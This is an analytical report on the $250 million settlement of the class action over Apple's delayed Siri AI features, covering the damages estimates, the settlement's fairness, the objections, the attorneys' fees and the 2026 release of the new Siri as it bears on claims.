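| | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C |
|---|---|---|---|
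| Price | $900 | $1,000 | $1,060 |
| Storage | 128 GB | 256 GB | 256 GB |
| Siri | Basic | Basic | AI-enhanced |

Phones B and C differ only in Siri and price, so someone who picks C values the better Siri at $60 or more. Each person answers a series of such questions with different combinations of features and prices. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature raises the chance that people choose a phone, and how much each extra dollar lowers it. If adding the better Siri attracts as many people as cutting the price by $55, the feature's estimated value is $55, or 5.5 per cent of the price of a $1,000 phone.

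Choosing between whole phones is closer to what people do in a shop than telling researchers what they would pay for a better Siri. Few people have ever had to put a price on one feature of a phone.

Gaskin compared an iPhone that "Includes Basic Siri" with one that "Includes an AI Enhanced Siri" and concluded that the difference added 5.5 per cent to the price. The lawyers' motion gives this result but omits the number of people he surveyed, the other features he showed them and the margin of error. It refers readers to his declaration for the details.

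Colin Weir, the plaintiffs' economist, applied the percentage to Apple's sales data:

| Step | Result |
|---|---:|
| Average price of an eligible phone | about $1,110 |
| Overpayment per phone, at 5.5 per cent | $61.06 |
| Overpayment on all 37,078,131 phones | $2,264,064,781 |
| The $250 million fund as a share of that total | 11% |
| The money left for claimants after costs, as a share | 7.7% |

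The money left after costs covers 7.7 per cent of the estimated overpayment, so it can repay the average loss of $61.06 per phone in full as long as buyers claim for no more than 7.7 per cent of the phones. The full recovery that claimants can expect therefore depends on most buyers not claiming, and is not evidence that Apple is paying for most of the harm.

### How reliable is the estimate?

Conjoint surveys are common in consumer cases, but scholars have questioned how well they isolate the value of one feature. Chao and Donovan (2021) ran two such surveys for *Does Conjoint Analysis Reliably Value Patents?* and reported serious problems with using the method in patent disputes, where courts also have to separate one component's value from the rest of a product. They did not study Siri, but a similar worry applies. A survey that lists "AI Enhanced Siri" beside a handful of other features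 may make people care about it more than they would in a shop, where they are also considering the camera, the battery and their old phone's cracked screen.

The wording of the comparison may also push the estimate up. Gaskin tested a phone that "includes" the better Siri, but Apple had said some features would arrive over the following year. A buyer who understood this was paying for promised features, which are worth less than features that already work.

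Apple's prices are another difficulty for the plaintiffs. The iPhone 16 started at $799, the same as the iPhone 15 a year earlier, and Apple did not raise the price of the iPhone 15 Pro when it announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024. If the announcement added 5.5 per cent to the phone's market price, one might expect some sign of it. The plaintiffs could answer that Apple would have had to cut prices without the AI features, particularly on a phone that was already nine months old. That may be true, but it is hard to prove.

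In one respect, the $2.26 billion figure understates what Apple risked, because it leaves out the fixed minimum awards in some state laws. New York's false-advertising law, for example, sets a minimum of $500 for a successful plaintiff, about eight times the average loss in Weir's calculation.

Small changes in the percentage make a large difference to whether the settlement looks fair. Each percentage point is worth about $412 million across the class:

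| Premium | Loss per phone | Loss for the whole class | $250 million as a share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.5% | $61 | $2.26 billion | 11% |
| 2.75% | $31 | $1.13 billion | 22% |
| 1% | $11 | $412 million | 61% |

### Why the lawyers accepted 11 per cent

The plaintiffs had not yet won anything when they agreed to settle in December 2025. To collect the full $2.26 billion, they would have had to defeat Apple's motion to dismiss, persuade the judge to certify a class, survive a request for judgment without a trial, win at trial and keep the verdict on appeal.

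In their motion, the lawyers stressed that the subject was new. They said they knew of no earlier case about AI advertising on this scale and that there were virtually no appeal decisions on AI products. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because advertising a feature that a product does not have is an old kind of false advertising, and a judge can decide whether "available now" was true without a theory of artificial intelligence.

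The more serious risks would have existed in a case about any phone feature. One was having to prove reliance, meaning that the advertising influenced the buyer. Apple said that people buy iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri. If the court had required each buyer to prove their own reasons, the case could not have gone ahead as a class action, because no court can hear 36 million individual explanations.

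A nationwide class was also uncertain, because Apple disputed that California law could cover every buyer. If Apple had won that point, buyers in some states might have recovered nothing.

To win, the plaintiffs would have had to get past four stages: dismissal, class certification, judgment without trial, and the trial itself. With a 60 per cent chance at each stage, they would have won only about 13 per cent of the time, and the case would have been worth about $293 million on average, even if every win brought the full $2.26 billion. At 75 per cent for each stage, the average would have been about $716 million, and $250 million would look cheap for Apple. Nobody can know the real odds, but the settlement makes sense only if the plaintiffs' chances were fairly poor or the true damages were well below the experts' figure, both of which seem quite likely.

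Whether the amount is fair also depends on how much the lawyers knew when they agreed to it. They eventually reviewed 14,471 documents from Apple, totaling 38,315 pages, along with videos and spreadsheets. Apple had given them some documents for the October mediation, but it didn't hand over the first set in the ordinary course of the lawsuit until 3 December 2025, five days before the parties reached a deal. The lawyers' later review could have given them a reason to withdraw, but by then they had already negotiated the main terms.

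The plaintiffs' lawyers write that they obtained "sworn testimony" from Apple personnel, but their motion mentions only written answers and one interview, and no depositions, in which they could have questioned Apple's executives under oath. If Apple's internal emails show that it knew in June 2024 that the features would be late, the plaintiffs' case was stronger than the public record suggests. The lawyers have seen more of that evidence than class members have, and they still recommend the deal.

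### Does a late feature repay the buyer?

Apple also argued that buyers would have no loss once it delivered the missing features. The buyers' lawyers told the judge that this argument could have left the class with nothing, even if they proved the advertising was misleading.

They cited *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard* (2013), in which a federal judge in southern California refused to certify a class after the company issued a software update, writing that the plaintiffs "now have just what they paid for". The decision was about class certification, though, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. Loeb & Loeb note that the settlement left the argument untested in the Siri case but think it could be a powerful defence in future ones.

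As a matter of common sense, getting the feature late makes up for part of the loss. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in October 2024 waited about two years for the improved Siri, which AARP reports was still a beta version when it came out with iOS 27. If that person keeps the phone for four years, they will have had the feature for only half that time. If the $61 is spread evenly over the four years, they lost about $30 worth of use.

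People who sold, broke or traded in their phones before the update got nothing from it. Apple's promise of a better Siri may have raised the resale price a little, but the feature itself would have done that too. A buyer who would have chosen a cheaper phone in 2024 cannot go back and do so when the software arrives.

The update could also be better than Apple originally promised, which would make up for some of the wait. But AI assistants have improved so much since 2024 that a feature that would have set the iPhone apart then may be ordinary now.

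So Apple's argument should reduce the damages but not eliminate them. The plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledged that the premium for a delayed feature might be smaller than the 5.5 per cent their expert had calculated for one that never came. If the delay cost buyers half the premium, the whole class lost about $1.13 billion and the settlement recovers 22 per cent of that.

Timing also strengthened Apple's position. In December 2025 the features were still missing and the lawsuit was embarrassing, but at a trial in 2027 or 2028, Apple's lawyers could have shown the jury a new Siri running on the plaintiffs' own phones.

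### How the amount compares with other settlements

The lawyers' best comparison is a class action over faulty MacBook keyboards. In 2023 another judge in the same federal district approved a settlement of that case worth about 9 to 28 per cent of the estimated damages. The Siri deal's 11 per cent is close to the bottom of that range, though the lawyers write that the deal "falls well within the acceptable range" of approved settlements. The four other settlements in their motion can't be compared in this way, because the lawyers list the size of each fund and class but not the estimated damages.

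As a rough comparison, the Siri advertising fund comes to about $6.90 per class member before costs. The Apple Watch settlement came to about $37 and the Nexus 6P settlement to $19.50, but both of those cases were about faulty products. The iPhone slowdown settlement came to only $3.44 at its $310 million minimum, even though the problem affected how people's phones worked every day. For buyers whose phones worked normally, $6.90 does not look unusually low.

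Ryan Clarkson, whose firm brought the first case, told AARP that the fund was "the largest advertising settlement in history". Whether that is true depends on what counts as an advertising case. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to about $10 billion to buy back diesel cars it had marketed as clean and compensate their owners. Even a record settlement would be little evidence of fairness, because a fund for 36 million people has to be large to pay each of them a meaningful amount.

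The settlement is small for Apple, at about 0.6 per cent of the roughly $41 billion it took in from the eligible phones, an estimate based on their number and average price. If the experts were right about the premium, Apple keeps about $2 billion of the overpayments. A company deciding whether to advertise an unfinished feature might find that an acceptable risk.

Some outside commentators thought buyers were getting too little. Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, wrote that $25 was not much consolation for someone who had bought an $800 phone because of the missing features. But he could not think of an obviously better remedy. He pointed out that a longer return period would help little because most people no longer have their old phone. His criticism is somewhat weaker now that the lawyers predict at least $61, although someone who bought the phone for Siri may have lost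 more than that.

On the evidence so far, $250 million is at the low end of a reasonable settlement. The strongest argument for it is that buyers could not realistically have expected to win $2.26 billion. That figure is based on the plaintiffs winning on every issue and buyers never getting the features.

### The five plaintiffs who opposed the deal

On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the lawyers asked for preliminary approval, five people who had sued Apple filed an opposition. They were Michael Accardi, Brian Beach, Sam Leone, Amanda Marrocco and Adam Ragsdale. Their law firm, Pomerantz, was on the executive committee, a group of firms that helped the three lead firms run the case. Members of such a committee normally share in the fee, so Pomerantz was opposing a deal it would probably earn money from.

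They objected mainly to how the settlement divides the money, not to the total. They told the judge that it did not properly reflect "the vastly differing values of the claims of different class members". They asked her to consider subclasses, which would have let groups of buyers with stronger or larger claims receive more. Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026) also reports that they argued some members were entitled to more damages.

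In her July order, published by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Wise rejected the request for two reasons. She wrote that the Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone, and that the five had not raised the point or proposed a subclass in their complaint in *Accardi v. Apple*.

Her first reason is enough to answer an objection based on the price of the phone, because the sums involved are small. *Apple to pay iPhone buyers $250 million* (Mercury News, 2026) gives phone prices from $599 to more than $1,200. A 5.5 per cent loss would be $33 on the cheapest phone and $66 on a $1,200 one. With a flat payment of $61, the buyer of the $1,200 phone would be $5 short, and the buyer of the cheapest would get $28 more than they lost. Checking what each person paid could cost more than the correction is worth.

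But the same reason does not address differences in state law. A New York buyer who could seek at least $500 may have a more valuable claim than someone in a state that allows only actual losses, even if they bought identical phones. The judge's order does not mention this difference, and her short quotations from the opposition do not show whether the five relied on it. Subclasses could have accounted for it, but each might have needed its own lawyers, and negotiations would have taken longer.

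The second reason is less convincing. The five wrote their complaint against Apple in 2025, before there was any settlement money to divide. Plaintiffs sometimes propose state subclasses at that stage, so the five's failure to do so was a fair point against them. But it doesn't show whether the division is fair to the other 36 million members, which the judge must decide for herself at the final hearing.

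None of the five is among the 65 people the judge appointed to represent the class. They can still object as ordinary class members until the deadline.

### Are the lawyers asking for too much?

The lawyers are asking for up to 28 per cent of the fund. American courts usually judge such requests both as a percentage of what the lawyers won and as a multiple of the value of their work.

The Ninth Circuit's benchmark for the first method is 25 per cent. A judge can award more for an exceptional result or an unusually risky case, or less if 25 per cent would overpay the lawyers, but must explain why. The benchmark would give the lawyers $62.5 million here. The software developer Manton Reece, quoted by Tsai, guessed that figure in May and complained that such lawsuits are now rarely about the customers.

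Other judges in the district have differed on lawyers' fees in consumer cases against Apple. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) cut a requested 33 per cent to 25 per cent in a case over alleged breach of contract and false advertising. But *Apple Users' Attys Near OK On $28.5M Fees For Privacy Deal* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that the judge in the Siri privacy case called a fee of 30 per cent of the $95 million fund "legally appropriate". In the slowdown case, which is closer in size to this one, the lawyers' $80.6 million was 26 per cent of the minimum fund.

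Under the second method, a judge multiplies the hours worked by reasonable hourly rates to get a figure called the lodestar. By May 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers had recorded 12,723.69 hours worth $11,912,039.50, an average of about $936 an hour. A $70 million fee would be almost 5.9 times that total, or about $5,500 an hour.

Courts often allow a multiple above one because lawyers in class actions are paid only if they succeed. A lawyer who loses half of their cases needs to earn more than the normal rate on the others. Even so, 5.9 is high. In *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002), the Ninth Circuit approved a fee of 28 per cent, the same percentage as here, but the multiple was 3.65. In 20 of the 24 other large settlements the court looked at, the multiple was between 1 and 4.

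The lawyers have done more work since May, which will lower the multiple, but it would still be 4.7 if their recorded time grew by a quarter. Even a fee at the 25 per cent benchmark would be more than five times the value of the work they had recorded by May.

The lawyers' hours arguably shouldn't count for much, because lawyers paid by the hour can earn more by dragging out a case, while a percentage fee rewards them for getting a good settlement quickly. These lawyers reached a $250 million settlement with Apple within nine months of the first complaint, and a slower case might have ended worse for buyers. They also risked going unpaid, since Apple could have won its motion to dismiss.

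But the quick settlement limited how much the lawyers had to put in. They had spent about $349,000 on expenses by May and never had to prepare for a trial. Much of the fund's size also comes from the number of iPhones Apple sells. Negotiating for 37 million phones takes more work than for 3.7 million, but not ten times as much, so some judges award lawyers a smaller percentage of very large funds.

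A fee above the benchmark would be hard to justify for a settlement that recovers 11 per cent of the estimated damages and came before any important ruling. There is a good case for going below it. If Judge Wise limited the fee to four times the value of the work recorded by May, the lawyers would get about $47.6 million and claimants would share another $22.4 million. That would add almost $8 per phone if buyers made valid claims for 2.85 million phones.

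The lawyers had to file their fee request by 16 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline for objections, and MacRumors reported on it that week. They predict a payment of $61.06, which lets them say that people who claim will recover everything the experts think they lost. But a smaller fund would pay the same amount if fewer people claimed, so the judge has good reason to give more weight to the 11 per cent.

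### Objections since claims opened

There was no sign of a new objection by 7 December, when Lake reported that class members still had two weeks to file one. This is weak evidence that people are satisfied, because most have too little at stake to write to a court, and the lawyers' fee request has been available only since mid-November.

Few objections would help the lawyers at the final hearing, because courts treat the reaction of class members as one sign of whether a deal is fair. But a low number should not count for much here. Someone who expects $61 for filling in a short form has little reason to complain, and someone who ignored the email may not know there is anything to complain about. The judge would learn more from a detailed objection by a state attorney general, or by buyers whose state law gives them much larger claims, than from the total number of objections.

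## Did the June 2026 developer conference affect the settlement, and has the new Siri arrived?

Nothing in the court record suggests that the conference shaped the settlement. The two sides had agreed on the main terms six months before the keynote of Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC) on 8 June 2026, and they filed the agreement in May because of the court's deadlines. Apple announced the new Siri at the conference and released a beta (test) version on 14 September for all seven iPhone models in the settlement. Buyers who now have the new Siri can almost certainly still claim.

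### Who linked the settlement to the conference

The conference and the settlement are linked mostly because news reports mentioned them together. Nellis's Reuters report, *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M*, said Apple executives had confirmed they would unveil the new Siri features at the conference the following month. FindLaw, a legal information site, repeated this and expected the features to be the ones Apple had described in 2024. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* also told readers to look out for Siri at the June keynote.

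None of these reports said that Apple settled because of the conference, though a company about to relaunch a product has an obvious reason to end a lawsuit about the first launch. Apple said it settled "to stay focused on doing what we do best". Its full statement, which AARP printed, doesn't mention the conference or a new Siri. It lists features Apple had already released and describes the lawsuit as being about "two additional features".

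Apple's timetable was also public before the settlement. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors in April that the personalised Siri would come out in 2026, according to MacRumors (2026).

### Why the parties filed in May

Clarkson Law Firm's motion for preliminary approval gives the dates of the events that led to the May filing. The conference and the first hearing date are included for comparison.

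| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | The parties reach a settlement in principle |
| 18 December 2025 | They tell the court, which gives them until 18 March to file the deal or report on progress |
| 13 March 2026 | They ask for five more weeks because they still disagree on some terms |
| 23 March 2026 | They hold a third day of mediation |
| Week of 6 April 2026 | The mediator receives further legal arguments |
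| 16 April 2026 | They ask for two more weeks to finish the documents and collect signatures |
| 5 May 2026 | The plaintiffs file the agreement |
| 8 June 2026 | Apple gives the WWDC keynote |
| 17 June 2026 | First date set for the preliminary approval hearing |

A seven-week extension from 18 March would have ended on 6 May, and the plaintiffs filed on 5 May. If the parties had met the original deadline, the agreement could have been public almost 12 weeks before the conference.

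The dates also make it less likely that Apple was rushing to finish the case before the keynote. The first hearing date was nine days after the keynote, so Apple could not have counted on having even preliminary approval in time. Filing in May also renewed news coverage of the old Siri advertising just as reporters were writing about the new version.

The dates cannot show what either side was thinking. As early as December, Apple may have wanted to avoid arguing in court about the missing features while it was advertising their replacement. It may also have conceded something in March or April to get the agreement signed before June. The mediation was confidential, so there is no public record of who conceded what.

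The plaintiffs' lawyers had their own reason to settle before the new Siri came out, because its release would help Apple argue that buyers had lost little or nothing. Their motion lists the timing of the features' "ultimate deployment" among the risks of continuing the case. The coming release probably affected the negotiations, even if the conference date did not.

The conference did not change the settlement. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the keynote, Judge Wise gave preliminary approval to the same $250 million fund and $95 cap.

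### What Apple announced and released

Apple calls the new version "Siri AI". In its press release of 8 June, Apple (2026) described an assistant that can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen or in the camera's view, and carry out tasks in apps. It can also look up current information on the web, hold longer conversations and help with writing. A separate Siri app stores past conversations.

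Developers could test most of this from the day of the keynote. The public got it with iOS 27, the iPhone software that Apple released on 14 September. Apple announced in its newsroom that day that Siri AI "is here", but the release notes, reprinted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, say it "is rolling out to users".

Siri AI uses AI models on the phone and on Apple's servers. It finds personal information through the Spotlight index, the catalogue behind the phone's search function, which Apple says works entirely on the device. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the new assistant.

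### Has Apple delivered what it promised in 2024?

Apple's 2024 announcement included three ambitious Siri functions, and its 2026 descriptions cover all of them:

| Promised in June 2024 | Apple's description in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use personal information on the phone to answer questions | Siri can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email or a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message |
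| Understand what is on the screen | Siri can suggest what to bring to a potluck dinner mentioned in a text message |
| Carry out tasks in and across apps | Siri can draft an email, or edit and share a set of photos |

The iOS 27 release notes list the same three functions as part of Siri AI. Going by those notes, Apple has delivered what was missing, including the "two additional features" in its May statement. Apple's product page lists Messages, Music and Reminders among the apps in which Siri can act.

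It is harder to tell how well the functions work. In March 2025, an Apple manager said the unreleased version worked between two-thirds and 80 per cent of the time, and the iOS 27 release notes give no comparable figure. Engadget found in early testing that Siri AI could answer complex questions, but that is a different skill from finding one detail among years of a person's messages.

Apple's 2024 example of the mother's flight is a good test of the new Siri. MacRumors' *Siri Lawsuit* (2026) describes the demonstration, in which Siri used Mail and Messages to answer questions about the flight and a lunch reservation. The 2026 hotel example requires the same kind of search, but the flight question is harder because Siri must also check live information. The answer is of little use if either step goes wrong.

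The functions may also work better in some apps than in others. Siri AI can search personal information in another company's app only if the developer has connected the app to Spotlight, so someone who keeps their travel plans in an unconnected app may still not get the answer they want. Apple advertised "hundreds" of new actions in 2024, but its June 2026 press release gives no number.

### Which phones get it, and in which languages?

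All seven eligible models can run Siri AI, so nobody in the class has to buy a newer phone to get the functions Apple promised in 2024. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) lists the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max, and "iPhone 16 models or later", which includes the 16e.

Two of the new extras, more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, need a newer phone. They depend on Apple's most powerful on-device model, which runs on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models and later phones, but not on any phone in the settlement. Their absence does not mean Apple has broken its 2024 promise, because they were not among the delayed functions. Their absence could still disappoint people who bought an iPhone 16 because Apple marketed it as designed for Apple Intelligence.

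Siri AI was available only in English at first. At its September iPhone event, Apple promised to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, Engadget reported. Apple announced "more languages" in its newsroom on 26 October.

The language delay also affected class members, since many people in the United States use their phones in Spanish and had to wait about six weeks longer than English speakers. The October list did not include Chinese or Vietnamese, although other Apple Intelligence features support both. A buyer in California who uses an iPhone 16 in Vietnamese may still be waiting, unless they switch the phone to a supported language.

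Apple also held Siri AI back from iPhones in the European Union and from China. This matters little for the settlement, because class members must live in the United States.

Some Apple Intelligence features, such as image generation, have daily usage limits because they rely on powerful server models. Most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, include a higher allowance. It is unclear how far, if at all, the limits affect the three Siri functions promised in 2024. If they do, heavy users might have to pay for unrestricted use of functions Apple had advertised as part of the phone.

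### How late was it?

In June 2024 Apple said the later features would arrive "over the course of the next year". The new Siri arrived about 15 months after that year ended. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 on its release date, 20 September 2024, waited six days less than two years. Someone who bought one on the last day of the class period, 29 March 2025, waited about 17 and a half months.

In March 2025, Apple gave its second estimate, saying it expected to release the features "in the coming year". Apple met that estimate if it meant during 2026, which is how Nellis describes the new schedule, but was late again, by six months, if it meant within 12 months.

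### What the release changes for the settlement

The release of Siri AI does not reduce what Apple has to pay or what a claimant can receive. The fund is fixed, and the payment formula has no deduction for buyers who now have the new Siri.

The settlement also did not require Apple to release the new Siri. The agreement that Clarkson Law Firm filed records only that Apple expects to add more Siri features, free of charge, in later updates. This sentence is in the recitals, the background statements before the terms, and it doesn't give a date or name the features. If Apple had postponed the new Siri again in September, class members could not have used the agreement to demand its release.

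The plaintiffs' lawyers nevertheless mention the expected features when describing the settlement's benefits in their motion. That deserves little weight, because Apple had already said in its September 2025 motion to dismiss, before the first mediation, that it would provide the missing functions free.

The agreement does not require Apple to keep Siri AI's functions working, take them out of beta or add more languages. If Apple withdrew them after the settlement took effect, an owner might have a new claim under consumer law, but probably not a claim that Apple had broken the agreement.

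The release matters to people thinking of opting out because they would be suing over a feature that is now on their phone, and Apple would certainly point this out. People who stay in the class do not have to answer that argument to be paid.

### Can buyers who now have the new Siri still claim?

Claimants must certify that, when they bought the phone, they expected one of the new Siri features "and did not receive it". Claimants with iOS 27 might hesitate to certify this, because they now have the feature.

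The whole statement more naturally refers to the time of purchase. The form puts "at the time of purchase" before both "expected" and "did not receive", so someone who bought a phone in October 2024 without the promised Siri can truthfully sign, whatever Apple added two years later. The lawsuit was also about what buyers paid for at the time.

The other reading, that "did not receive it" means "has never received it", would have strange results. If two people bought the same iPhone on the same day and only one has installed iOS 27, Verita would reject that person's claim and pay the other's. It would also have shut out many buyers before they could file, because Apple released Siri AI a week before claims opened.

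The strict reading is still possible because the form does not explicitly state that buyers who now have Siri AI may claim. Clarkson Law Firm's page for buyers, *Apple Intelligence False Advertising*, does not address the question either. It describes eligibility by model and purchase date and refers readers to the official website.

News coverage has generally assumed that these buyers qualify. In *Bought an iPhone 2 years ago?*, published by Android Authority the day claims opened, Schenck (2026) wrote that Siri was finally getting much better and encouraged people who had bought phones in 2024 and 2025 to claim anyway. AARP describes the new Siri and explains how to file, without suggesting that the new Siri affects claims. Their reading isn't binding, but it fits the form's wording. Buyers who want confirmation can ask Verita before the deadline.

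### Why claims opened a week after iOS 27

Because the notices were delayed by three weeks, claims opened one week after Apple released Siri AI instead of about two weeks before. Buyers began receiving settlement emails as the new Siri was reaching their phones.

There is no direct evidence that Apple wanted good news about Siri to arrive before some 36 million notices about the old advertising. It is possible, because Apple presumably already knew roughly when iOS 27 would come out when its lawyers proposed the new date in late August. But preparing a website and mailing list for so many people could also easily have taken longer than planned.

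Apple pays the same amount however many people claim, but the timing could have affected how much each claimant gets. Some buyers may not have claimed because they assumed the update made them ineligible, or because they were less annoyed once they had the new Siri. Publicity for the new Siri may have reminded others of the old promise and led them to claim. If the timing discouraged more claims than it prompted, each claimant will get a larger payment.
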